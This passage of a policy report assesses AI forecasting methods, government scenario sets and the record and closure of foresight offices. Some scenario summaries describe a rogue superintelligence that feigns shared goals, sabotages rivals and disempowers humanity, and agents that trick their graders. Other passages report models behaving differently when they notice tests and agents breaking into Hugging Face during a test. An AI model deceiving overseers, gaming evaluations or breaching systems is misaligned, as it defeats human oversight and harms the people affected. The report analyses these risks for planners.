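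The choice of trend also matters. In the earlier METR data that the OECD used, time horizons doubled every 2.5 months for science questions, every 7 months for software and every 20 months for driving. A transport ministry that applied the software trend to driverless lorries would expect them far too early.

Any of these trends could also run into a physical limit. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest training runs could need about 6 gigawatts of power by 2030, and that power could begin to limit growth around then. For comparison, all American data centres together were using about 20 gigawatts. But a power shortage might slow AI less than this suggests. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent gains in capability, though he still considers computing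 power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

An older approach extends the trend in computing power instead of task length. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, covers the best-known example, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model. Cotra estimated how much computation the human brain does, then projected when developers could afford a comparable amount for AI. Her median date was around 2050, and later analysts who put newer data into such models got dates around 2030.

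Estimates of the brain's computation vary by orders of magnitude, and how much this matters depends on how fast computing power grows. Suppose the estimate is too low by a factor of 1,000. If the computing power used to train the best models quadruples every year, as it has recently, the forecast date will be five years too early. If spending stops rising and only the chips improve, by about 30% a year, the forecast date will be 26 years too early.

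### The Canadian workshop's five scenarios

The scenarios that Cass-Beggs and da Mota prepared for the Ottawa workshop also cover who controls the AI, if anyone does. They combine three uncertainties. Capability has five levels, from a stall to superintelligence. Controllability is high or low. The number of developers at the frontier is many, a few (such as one each in the United States and China), or one. Together, these make 30 combinations.

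The British team used morphological analysis to narrow its list, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose the combinations they thought would teach security officials the most. They favoured extreme ones, which they considered harder to handle and more neglected.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Can people control it? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Barely better than in 2026 | Yes | Misuse by criminals and terrorists |
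| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at many tasks, but short of AGI | Mostly | Adopting AI too slowly or too fast |
| Hypercompetition | Superintelligence, with two or more owners | Yes | War between the owners |
| Hyperpower | Superintelligence, with one owner | Yes | Permanent tyranny |
| Rogue superintelligence | One or more superintelligent systems | No | Human extinction |

In the AI Stall scenario, nobody expects AGI before 2050. Businesses still change a great deal as they learn to use existing AI, as factories did with electricity, but faster. Attackers adopt AI sooner than defenders, and cheap autonomous weapons force armies to re-equip.

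In Precarious Precipice, AI completes computer tasks that take experts hours or days, and millions of humanoid robots are in workplaces or being tested in homes. Experts disagree about whether progress is slowing down or speeding up, and one breakthrough could lead to AGI. Countries that are slow to adopt AI fall behind their rivals in wealth and military power, but those that adopt it quickly may come to rely on systems that fail together, or may gradually leave people out of important decisions. All countries face the same pressure, so it is hard for any one to hold back alone.

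Hypercompetition has two versions. In one, five companies in three countries each control a superintelligent system, and governments either leave the companies alone or have come under their influence. In the other, the American and Chinese governments each control one. They might settle into a stable standoff, but the early period would be very dangerous because each side could misjudge the other.

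In the Hyperpower scenario, one company or government is the first to build advanced AI and uses it to hold back everyone else. A small group that controlled the system could impose its values on future generations. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that the most reliable safeguard might be joint control by rival military powers, since each could retaliate if another tried to seize the system.

In the last scenario, a reckless developer wins the race with a system that nobody can control. The system pretends to share human goals while it still needs people to build things for it. It sabotages possible competitors, acquires its own factories, and finally destroys or disempowers humanity.

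This set is much more extreme than the British or OECD ones, with superintelligence by 2030 in three of its five scenarios. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would require plans. That is a good reason to include such scenarios, but it doesn't show that three in five is the right proportion.

The selection also depends on debatable assumptions. Cass-Beggs and da Mota left out worlds where AI stays at about human level. They expected that stage to be brief because the owner of one human-level system could run many copies at high speed and have them improve the next one. But Sarma and colleagues describe a rival view in which a decade or more separates AI that can fully automate research from superintelligence, because hardware, data or new ideas remain scarce. In that case, a government could face a decade or more that none of the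 five scenarios covers.

The other assumption is that AI below human level will be mostly controllable. In the British Open Frontier scenario, by contrast, operators occasionally lose control of much weaker systems. The Canadian scenarios are therefore of little use to officials planning for a serious but survivable loss of control.

Two of the scenarios also depend on people being able to control a superintelligence, which the workshop's organisers considered highly unlikely. The organisers kept these two because some companies and policymakers are aiming for that control.

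### Stories with dates

Scenario writers can also tell a story year by year, so that readers see what causes what. *The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), does this in five scenarios. They differ mainly in whether automated research speeds up AI progress or progress levels off, and in whether one developer dominates or several compete. Each scenario has two endings.

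In the Plateau scenario, companies run out of good training data in 2026, and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks. In early 2027 the leading company, the fictional FrontierAI, bets on a training run five times larger than any before it. If the run disappoints, investors pull out, but cheap, modest AI spreads widely and people have time to adapt. If it succeeds, a competitor releases a similar model that anyone can download, hackers remove the model's safeguards by December 2027, and a wave of cyberattacks follows.

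Splitting the story at one event shows officials what to watch for and how little time they might have afterwards. It also makes a single training run seem more decisive than it would probably be, because several companies would try similar things within months of each other and some would succeed only partly.

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a single timeline. It runs from the AI of 2025 through automated AI research to superintelligence within a few years, and splits into two outcomes only near the end. Sarma and colleagues call it the most detailed public account of the view that current methods, with more computing power, will soon lead to AGI.

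So much detail makes the exact story unlikely. Suppose a story has ten turning points, and each has an 80% chance of going as written if all the earlier ones did. The chance that the whole story comes true is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Readers often find a detailed story more likely, because each added detail makes it easier to imagine. But a story with dates is easy to check, while almost no evidence could disprove an undated scenario about "slower progress". For example, CFG's Plateau scenario has progress levelling off further by late 2026, which did not happen.

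RAND researchers have also studied how AGI would affect relations between countries, and one of their reports describes eight outcomes. According to Sarma and colleagues, Chessen and Chowdhury, also of RAND, propose comparing such futures by how concentrated AI ownership is, who governs AI and how quickly it improves, in *Pivots and Pathways on the Road to Artificial General Intelligence Futures* (2025). This approach takes the date of AGI as given, so it complements extrapolation, which gives dates but does not address who would hold power afterwards.

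### Surveys, markets and tournaments

A survey is the simplest way to get a numerical forecast. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when there would be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", and they published the results in a journal in October 2025. Sarma and colleagues report that the median answer was 2047, which was 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before.

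The answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. When Grace and colleagues asked about the full automation of labour instead, the median answer was 2116, 69 years after the 2047 median. The RAND review defines high-level machine intelligence in two ways, first as machines that outperform people at every task and later as machines that do most jobs at least as well as a typical person. The second definition is much easier to meet. A minister who hears "experts say 2047" learns little without knowing which question the experts answered. The answers are also from 2023, before most of the progress that METR's newer figures measure.

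Surveys with narrower questions produce answers that people can check. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published results from an expert panel it surveys repeatedly. One question was whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous math problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave it an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it only 30%.

A year later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved one of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). This counts in favour of the first group, but only by a factor of 2.7 (81/30). Researchers would need many such results to know whose probabilities to trust.

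Prediction platforms such as Metaculus combine estimates from many forecasters, who can update them at any time. The median Metaculus date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. However, a platform needs questions that can eventually be settled, so its definition of AGI is narrower and easier to meet than most. In real-money markets, traders also have little reason to commit money for decades.

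Another method is the forecasting tournament, in which participants discuss their predictions. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts on various dangers spent months in structured debate with "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions. Ezra Karger and colleagues reported in 2025 that the two groups still disagreed substantially about the risks from AI afterward.

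That result makes it less likely that a Delphi survey, which usually takes much less time, would settle the disagreement. It also suggests that the two sides don't disagree mainly because one has overlooked facts. The tournament can't show which side is right, because skill at predicting next year's elections may not carry over to events without precedent.

### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, players take on roles such as minister, general or company director, receive news of a crisis in stages, and decide what to do. The organisers want to find out what people would do, what information they would lack, and where nobody would have the authority to act. They can do this without estimating how likely the crisis is.

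RAND ran a series of such exercises in 2024 about the aftermath of AGI. Joel Predd, Matt Chessen and Gregory Smith published the results in 2025 as *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*. According to Sarma and colleagues, the policies that participants recommended varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

Organisers of a crisis exercise decide much of its result if they fix the date of AGI in advance. A team of officials that believes AGI is five years away might propose a new agency and a treaty, while a team that believes it is six months away might ask which data centres it can legally shut down immediately. It is better to run the same crisis several times with different lead times and look for decisions that all the teams make.

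Exercises are also limited by their small groups, in which a confident player can sway everyone else. If one team closes a data centre and another doesn't, the difference may be due to the players rather than the policy.

### Gaps in the field

Sarma and colleagues trace much of the disagreement about AI's future to three questions: whether current methods can reach AGI with more computing power, how quickly AI will then improve itself, and how quickly the economy will adopt it. Many forecasts differ because they are about different things. One expert may predict AGI by 2030 and another little effect on jobs before 2045, and both could be right. American manufacturing took two to four decades to show productivity gains from electricity after factories began adopting it. ChatGPT, by contrast, had 100 million users within two months, but signing up for a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding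 a factory.

The review finds that estimates from surveys, markets and models of computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and treats this agreement as a stronger signal than any single method. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods are not really independent. Survey respondents, traders and modellers all see the same new AI systems, and many of them read each other's work. If they are all overreacting to those systems, their forecasts will be wrong in the same direction.

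The most serious gap is that almost no long-range AGI forecast can be checked yet, so nobody knows which methods to trust. No outside team has systematically replicated the best-known models of computing power or tried to find flaws in them. Leading tests of AI ability often become too easy within two years, and some test questions leak into training data, which makes AI systems look more capable than they are.

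Most forecasts are also unconditional. They may give a 20% chance of AGI by some date without showing how that chance would change if governments limited chip exports or funded more safety research. A minister can do little with such a number. The four OECD paths have the same problem, because they describe AI's abilities without showing how policy might alter them.

Another gap is information about how much AI contributes to AI research, which Sarma and colleagues consider the most important early sign of rapid progress. In April 2026, AI companies held nearly all of the detailed data. METR has since gained some access, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up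 probably came from AI's help with research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so a government using the estimate in a scenario would have to take much of it on trust.

The review has weaknesses. It is not a systematic survey of the literature, and AI models wrote most of the first draft under the direction of the RAND researchers, who then checked and revised it. They found invented citations and outdated facts, and believe any remaining errors don't affect the conclusions. The review also assumes that AI investment and progress will continue in some form, and deliberately leaves out a long stagnation. An office that relied on it alone would have no analysis of the future described in Progress Stalls and AI Stall, in which AI barely improves and governments spend the next decade dealing with the systems they already have.

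## How accurate and how useful has government foresight been?

Government foresight has often described developments that later occurred, though often with the wrong dates, and there is little evidence on whether it improved decisions. Accuracy and usefulness are separate questions. Suppose a health ministry writes four scenarios and one comes close to what happens. If the ministry trains the same number of radiologists as it would have anyway, the scenarios were accurate but useless. Another ministry's scenarios might all be wrong, but writing them might persuade officials to make it easier for doctors to change specialty, which would help even if none of the scenarios occurred.

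### The British scenarios of 2023

The first British AI scenarios are set in 2030, so they can't be fully judged for another four years. But the Government Office for Science also listed turning points in 2025 that could lead to particular scenarios, and these can already be checked. Here are six of them.

| Turning point in 2025 | Scenario | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict disrupts the supply of advanced chips | Unpredictable Advanced AI | No |
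| Open-source developers succeed with systems that need less computing power | Unpredictable Advanced AI | Largely, though a Chinese company, DeepSeek, led the way |
| A shortage of data centres pushes developers towards narrow AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | No, general-purpose models stayed in front |
| Authoritarian states' AI products sell worldwide because they are cheap and capable | AI "Wild West" | Yes |
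| A new design ends fears that scaling has reached its limit | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Partly, but the gains came from new training methods |
| AI drives a major medical breakthrough and the public warms to it | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | No |

The turning points belong to different futures and could not all have happened, so the share that came true does not measure accuracy. The details are more informative. In the "Wild West" scenario, large businesses avoid AI from authoritarian states, but large American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash have adopted Chinese models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026).

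The scenario called AI Disappoints is already out of date. In it, AI in 2030 still struggles with complex reasoning and usually needs close supervision. By METR's measure, public models can already complete some tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. Investors could still lose interest, as they do in the scenario, but that would not make existing models less capable.

Of the scenarios, Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge has been the most accurate about capability so far. It describes a system that works on one task for days or weeks, and testers who can't tell whether the system behaves well only because it has noticed the test. Testers already face this problem. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that newer Claude models attacked less in a replayed hacking test and more often said they were being tested. Some of the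 experts whom officials consulted in 2023 thought the scenario was implausible by 2030, while others thought it was worth planning for. The team might have dropped this scenario, its most useful one, if it had kept only the most likely futures.

But the scenario was too optimistic about safety. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 agents took part. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, open-source agents that arrive in the late 2020s behave similarly, hijacking data and computing power to reach their goals. The real agents arrived sooner and belonged to a leading company.

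So late 2026 looks like a mixture of at least two of the scenarios. The Government Office for Science had said that the real future would probably be a mixture, but this makes the scenarios very hard to prove wrong, because nearly every extreme outcome appears in at least one of them and a reader can combine them to match almost any future.

A harder test is whether officials were right about which outcomes go together. In 2023, the experts thought that low use of AI fitted best with unsafe AI, because people and businesses would not trust it. The team's definition of high use also included public approval. But ChatGPT grew from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025, according to the Government Office for Science, although safety problems remained unsolved. AP-NORC found in October 2026 that most US adults think AI is developing too fast. People use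 AI heavily while worrying about it, a combination the 2023 scale could not represent. A department that expected distrust to slow adoption would have prepared too late.

### Slow paths that events have overtaken

The OECD offers its four AI scenarios as a baseline for analysing later developments. One of them, Progress Stalls, holds AI at its late-2024 level. By November 2026, nine months after publication, AI had passed that level, so the scenario could come true only if AI got worse.

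AI progress could still stall, but at a much higher level than the published path describes. A ministry that used that path as its cautious case would be planning for weaker AI than its staff can already buy.

The British update of June 2026 has a similar problem. In Slow Burn, its slowest scenario, AI in 2030 is still "limited at producing novel insights". The lowest point on the capability scale describes AI that supports discoveries but cannot drive breakthroughs on its own. Five months after publication, Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Understanding AI reported.

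The mathematician Levent Alpöge guided Claude's approach, so a defender of Slow Burn could give him much of the credit. That defence does not work for another result from the same autumn. Computer scientists had long assumed that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time to solve, and many other results relied on this assumption. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) reported that an internal Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm with no human input.

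A better defence of Slow Burn is that computers can check proofs, and the scenario already has AI outperforming experts in fields with checkable answers. AI is still much less impressive in other research. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models tasks from its own work and found that they reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). Officials could therefore keep a slow scenario for 2030, but its AI should be excellent at mathematics and uneven elsewhere.

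All three slow scenarios underestimated how capable AI would be. Publication delays probably explain part of this. The first British report is dated January 2024 but came out in April 2025. If time horizons double every seven months, they grow more than fourfold in those 15 months (2^(15/7) ≈ 4.4).

### Jobs and productivity

The social effects have come more slowly than the technical ones. AI Disrupts the Workforce describes a 2030 in which automation has caused net job losses, falling wages, protests and strikes, along with a significant rise in productivity. This could still come true in the next four years, but AI much more general than the kind in the scenario has so far had milder effects.

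The best recent figures come from the United States, where white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023 while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs, according to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). The researchers behind the figures attribute the shortfall to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs, and consider AI only a possible cause. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour rose 2.1% in a year, at the low end of its range over the past two years.

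The scenario's job losses may only be late, because companies need years to reorganise around AI. In that case the scenario is still a good warning. Laws, habits and the parts of jobs that AI does badly may instead keep the effects small for much longer. The 2026 British scenarios cover the first possibility well but the second poorly, since none of them combines very capable AI with low adoption.

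### Forty years of Japanese predictions

Japan has by far the best long-run record to check. Since 1971 its government has run a national Delphi survey about every five years, asking experts when they expect hundreds of possible developments, called topics, to happen over the next 30 years. The first survey had 644 topics and 2,482 respondents, and the fifth, in 1992, had 1,149 topics and 2,385 respondents.

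Panels of experts later graded each topic as fully realised, partly realised or not realised. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that about 70% of the topics from the first five surveys were at least partly realised. The next table, from the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), shows the results for each survey after roughly 20 years.

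| Survey | Graded in | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Most of the topics counted as successes were only partly realised, meaning that some of their contents had come true or that they had come true from only some points of view. If these topics got half credit, the surveys would score between 39% and 53%.

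The share of fully realised topics also fell from 28% to 10%, but the experts didn't necessarily get worse. From the third survey on, more topics were about explaining a phenomenon or about a technology coming into wide use. Wide use depends on social conditions and is hard to grade, so panels often chose "partly realised".

The figures also don't measure how well the surveys predicted timing. The graders did not compare predicted years with actual ones, because it is often hard to say exactly when a technology arrived. A technology expected in 1985 that appeared in 2008 still counted as a success. The percentages also don't show whether the surveys beat a simpler method. If three science journalists had written a list in an afternoon and 65% of it had come true, the 2,000 experts would seem to have added little.

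The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) later used a more careful procedure to check 1,596 topics from the fifth to seventh surveys. Researchers looked for evidence such as press releases and news articles, sent unclear topics to a network of experts, and had specialists review the results. Again, about 70% had come true at least in part, even though the list included 147 topics from the fifth survey that earlier graders had marked as unrealised.

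A high share of information technology topics were fully realised, while transport and energy topics did badly. In 1971, experts expected a worldwide reservation system for transport and large hotels by 1980. The early surveys described much of what people now do with the internet, though none used the word. Experts expected an international network of ISDN, a digital telephone standard, by 2004, but another technology replaced it first.

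Some other forecasts were too early or too late. Respondents to successive surveys kept pushing back the date when they expected a treatment to stop cancer from spreading, and in the ninth survey they expected one to reach general clinical use in 2032. In the sixth survey, they expected livestock to be cloned from ordinary body cells in 2015. Scientists announced Dolly, a sheep cloned this way, in February 1997, just after the experts had filled in the questionnaire.

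Yokoo blames the method for the cloning error. A Delphi survey reports the median answer and draws people towards it, so the few who see a breakthrough coming have little effect on the result. This is a serious weakness when the subject is AI, because the few experts who expect very rapid change are the ones whose reasons a ministry most needs to hear.

### American reports on the next 15 years

*Global Trends*, the US National Intelligence Council's series for incoming presidents, is harder to grade because it consists of broad judgements about world affairs instead of a list of topics. A columnist on the opinion site Townhall (2012) complained that the first edition, published in 1997 with forecasts to 2010, was worded too imprecisely to evaluate. For example, the council expected every country's "agenda" to change by 2010 without explaining what that meant.

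Another criticism, reported by The Washington Times (2012), is that one early edition mentioned neither al-Qaeda nor the possibility of a terrorist attack on American soil. Horowitz, who co-wrote a critical article about the series, told the newspaper that people in the 1990s knew the threat from non-state groups was growing but lacked the imagination to foresee something like the attacks of September 2001. Some readers might count this as a success because the trend was right, but an airport security official could have done little with it.

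Later reviews are also mixed. In *What the Intelligence Community Thought Would Happen in 2015*, Pavgi (2014) reviewed the edition from 2000 and concluded that people can "sort of" predict future chaos. James Wirtz and Roger George found several analytical biases in the edition about 2025, according to *Assessing Futures Intelligence* (2022) in Political Science Quarterly. They also note that scholars and intelligence officers have spent relatively little time on what makes such forecasts accurate or inaccurate.

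American intelligence analysts began reviewing their important estimates soon after they started writing them. The aim of these reviews, which they called post-mortems, was to find the most significant gaps in knowledge, not to measure how often the estimates were right. *How good is your batting average?* (Marchio, 2016) recounts that analysts were often asked how often they were right and found no question harder to answer.

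A foresight office can make its accuracy easier to judge by writing statements that could turn out to be false. "Terrorism will remain a concern" would be true in almost any future. "A terrorist attack will kill more than 1,000 people in the United States by 2010" would have been correct, but an office would have risked being wrong by publishing it.

### Did anyone make better decisions?

Foresight improves a decision only if officials read the work, change their minds, and choose something better than they would have otherwise. Most of the public evidence, such as the wide use of the British AI scenarios, covers only the first step. The health department's interviews helped improve its scenarios, but they can't show whether the department later made better choices about hospitals or staff.

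Results are a poor guide to the quality of a single decision. Suppose a ministry spends £20 million to make its training system more flexible, with a 30% chance of saving £200 million. The expected saving is £60 million, so the spending is sensible. But there is a 70% chance that it will look like a waste, and an auditor who saw only that result would probably criticise it.

The best way to test whether scenarios improve policy would be a controlled trial in which some policy teams, chosen at random, work with scenarios and the others plan as usual. Judges who don't know which team wrote which plan would then decide whether each plan could work under a range of conditions. Suppose half of the ordinary plans pass, and scenarios raise the share to 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting even that large a benefit at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need about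 170 teams in each group, and few governments have 340 teams with comparable problems.

Researchers have instead run smaller experiments on judgement, with mixed results. *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2015) found that experts changed their view of an investment according to how it fared in a scenario. They also became more inclined to choose flexible options, as advocates of foresight hope. But if a scenario can change opinion so directly, whoever chooses the scenarios has a lot of influence over the decision.

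Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports less encouraging results. He asked experts to work through detailed scenarios for the futures of countries such as Canada, then to estimate probabilities. They tended to overestimate the chances of too many outcomes, so their probabilities for competing outcomes added up to more than 100%, because the detailed stories had made each future seem more likely. Both works measured what people thought or preferred, and neither can show that a government did better in the end.

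### Should scenarios have probabilities?

A Townhall columnist argued that the only way to improve intelligence judgements is to check them in hindsight. People who share this view want to score judgements numerically. A common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

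Suppose that in June 2026 two officials had estimated the chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of the year. One said 2% and the other 20%. After the Riemann proof, the first would have a squared error of (1 − 0.02)², or about 0.96, and the second (1 − 0.20)², or 0.64. Without a proof, the errors would have been 0.0004 and 0.04. The government couldn't tell from one question who was the better forecaster, but it would have a good idea after a hundred.

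Scenarios don't fit this system well. The British ones overlap and, according to their report, reality is likely to combine them, so it would be unclear which had happened. They also leave out new British policy. If ministers prevent mass unemployment because they read about it in a scenario, that scenario will look inaccurate even though it was useful.

Data can narrow the range of possible futures even when nobody can calculate exact odds. Five months of new data, for example, were enough to show that part of Slow Burn was out of date. The Government Office for Science therefore overstates its case when it argues that uncertainty, unlike risk, "cannot be resolved by collecting more data". An office that never states odds also has trouble finding out whether it is usually too cautious.

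Sarma and colleagues take a middle position. They recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios, and advise planners not to spend time debating precise probabilities. They point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also think some forecasts are informative about the near future, particularly those based on trends in computing power and investment. They want senior officials to direct forecasting and scenario planning together, because in their experience this rarely happens by itself.

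The comparison with Taiwan is reasonable, but governments still have to choose which scenarios to prepare for. A defence ministry can imagine many wars but prepares for only a few, and it needs some idea of how likely each one is to choose among them. Most foresight work selects scenarios that are "plausible", but that term is too vague to be a good test of likelihood.

One way to combine the methods is to estimate the probability of events that would make a story more or less credible, without assigning probabilities to the stories themselves. Sarma and colleagues suggest two such events for AI: systems completing multi-week software projects without help, and the automation of more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise any plan that assumes slow progress.

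Forecasters could start on the first one now. Two working weeks is about 80 hours, which is 1.6 doublings from METR's 27 hours. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, public models would succeed at tasks that long half the time by about May 2027. An office could ask 20 forecasters how likely this is to happen by the end of June, and score the forecasts that summer. It could also ask how likely it would be under a particular policy, such as tighter limits on chip exports.

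Tetlock's results suggest that the office should collect the forecasters' probabilities before anyone spends a day working through the scenarios, and check that the probabilities of competing outcomes add up to 100%. Departments would still test their plans against the unlikely scenarios, but they would know how unlikely the forecasters thought each one was, and could later find out how accurate the forecasters had been.

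## Why do some foresight offices last while others are closed?

Foresight offices seem to last when several institutions use and pay for the work, so that no single new leader can end it. Offices have been closed despite having direct access to power or a basis in law. The evidence comes from only a few cases, though, and the offices that lasted may also have faced less political hostility.

The clearest examples of closures are in the United States, where the leading AI developers are also based. Congress closed one long-range office in 1995, and the executive branch closed two in 2025, one of which has since reopened in a smaller form.

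### Congress's Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 so that it would not have to rely on the president's agencies for advice on technology. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, sat on its board. Its staff wrote about 750 studies, most of which explained a technology and set out options for legislation. Few used scenarios, but some, such as the work on nuclear waste, looked decades ahead.

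In the 1994 elections, Republicans won both chambers of Congress for the first time in 40 years. They had promised to cut spending and wanted to start with Congress's own. They argued that other bodies could do the office's work and that its reports often arrived too late to influence a vote. Some also thought it favoured Democrats, and remembered its criticism of President Reagan's missile defence programme.

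Defenders replied that the office cost only a little over $20 million a year and could save far more by exposing one bad project. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman who had run the glass company Corning, led an unsuccessful effort to keep it open. The office closed in September 1995.

The complaint about speed was reasonable, since a two-year study can easily finish after the vote on the bill it was meant to inform. But Congress could have asked for shorter studies. Instead, it stopped funding the office, though it never repealed the law that created it. A 2019 attempt to revive the office with $6 million failed.

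### The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment

The Office of Net Assessment, founded in 1973, compared American military strength with that of other countries, often looking 20 to 30 years ahead. Andrew Marshall ran it until January 2015, when he was 93. The office had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. CNAS credits the office with foreseeing China's military challenge decades early.

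Outsiders can't tell how many of its other warnings were wrong, because much of the work was classified. The political scientist Eliot Cohen recalled that some studies went to only one or two readers (quoted in The New York Times, 2025).

On 13 March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to reassign the staff of the Office of Net Assessment and cancel its contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). He also asked for a plan to rebuild the office in line with the department's strategic priorities. The Pentagon said the staff would move to "mission-critical roles".

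Critics quickly objected. *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that closing the office would push the Pentagon towards short-term priorities and make a miscalculation about China more likely. *Eliminating the Pentagon’s think tank is a senseless mistake* (2025), an opinion piece in The Hill, called the decision "vendetta-driven".

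The office also had critics, including Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who had questioned its research contracts for years. The New York Times noted that the office took on high-risk research that others in the Pentagon avoided, and sometimes had no tangible or immediate results to show. That is normal for high-risk research and doesn't show that the office was a poor investment.

Hegseth restored the office in October 2025, seven months after its staff were told to take other jobs, but with a lower rank and a smaller budget. A list of senior posts from the Department of Defense (2026), updated that August, still has the director's job among former positions. This is consistent with the office having been revived at a lower rank, because the same part of the list includes posts that have lost rank.

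### The Strategic Futures Group

The Strategic Futures Group wrote the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends* reports. In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced that she was abolishing the group as part of a plan to cut her office by nearly half. She also scrapped the 2025 edition of the report, which already existed in draft.

According to ODNI's *Fact Sheet*, the group had neglected its purpose, and officials had used it to push a partisan agenda. Gabbard's team found that the draft broke professional standards of analysis to promote views that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities".

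Those standards require intelligence analysts, among other things, to explain how reliable their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, and stay independent of political considerations. Breaking them would be a serious failure, but ODNI gave no examples and dropped the report instead of publishing it, so outsiders cannot check the accusation against the draft.

The complaint about the president's priorities is weaker. If analysts conclude that rising seas will flood a naval base by 2045, that conclusion should be judged on the evidence, whatever the president's priorities are. Gabbard's team could fairly say that a report which ignored everything the president cared about would be of little use to him, but that would be a reason to add subjects to the draft.

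Former officials instead said the report's findings on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the report had ever had a political agenda and said that without it the country might be unprepared for threats such as climate change.

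Other decisions from the same period make this explanation more plausible. In March 2025, the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment left out climate change, although Dan Coats, who held Gabbard's job in President Trump's first term, had included it (Axios, *Climate change taken off spy agencies' global threat list*, 2025). The Center for Climate & Security (2026) sees the 2026 assessment as further evidence that the administration is politicising climate analysis, and warns that the government is losing its ability to study other future trends, including AI.

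So the climate findings were probably unwelcome, but that doesn't show that the draft was sound. Neither Sullivan nor the Center for Climate & Security is a neutral judge, because Sullivan served in the administration under which analysts did much of the work, and the Center exists to draw attention to climate risks.

ODNI probably didn't close the Strategic Futures Group mainly to save money. It estimated savings of $86 million a year from changes to four other units, but gave no figure for this one. Gabbard also told the intelligence agencies' research arm to work on near-term problems instead of "long-term concepts that may or may not be relevant". This suggests that she generally preferred immediate results, whatever she thought of the climate findings.

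Reviving *Global Trends* would take time because, as Straight Arrow News points out, analysts spend months on each edition while the outgoing administration is still in office. The president who takes office in January 2029 will have no new edition unless someone starts work on it in 2028.

### What remains in Washington

The best-protected American foresight unit is probably the one in the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO, which audits the government, works for Congress, so a cabinet secretary cannot close the unit. GAO began doing technology assessments in 2002, partly to fill the gap left by the Office of Technology Assessment. In 2018 it founded a Center for Strategic Foresight, which coordinates research on emerging trends.

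GAO does cover AI, but much of that work is about systems that already exist. In October 2026, for example, it reported on the Pentagon office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022. The office had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). This finding is useful to anyone worried about military AI today, but it doesn't help Congress prepare for what AI might be able to do in 2040.

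The count of long-range AI studies is still incomplete for the United States, where GAO or another agency may have published one. *Global Trends* would have been an obvious place for it. The 2021 edition discussed AI alongside other technologies, and each new edition gave analysts a chance to say more.

The National Intelligence Council itself still exists, and many departments have their own foresight staff. In Congress, a House rule has required nearly all standing committees since 1974 to do forecasting on the subjects they cover. People interviewed by the School of International Futures said that very few do, because nobody holds the committees to account.

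### A study of eight countries

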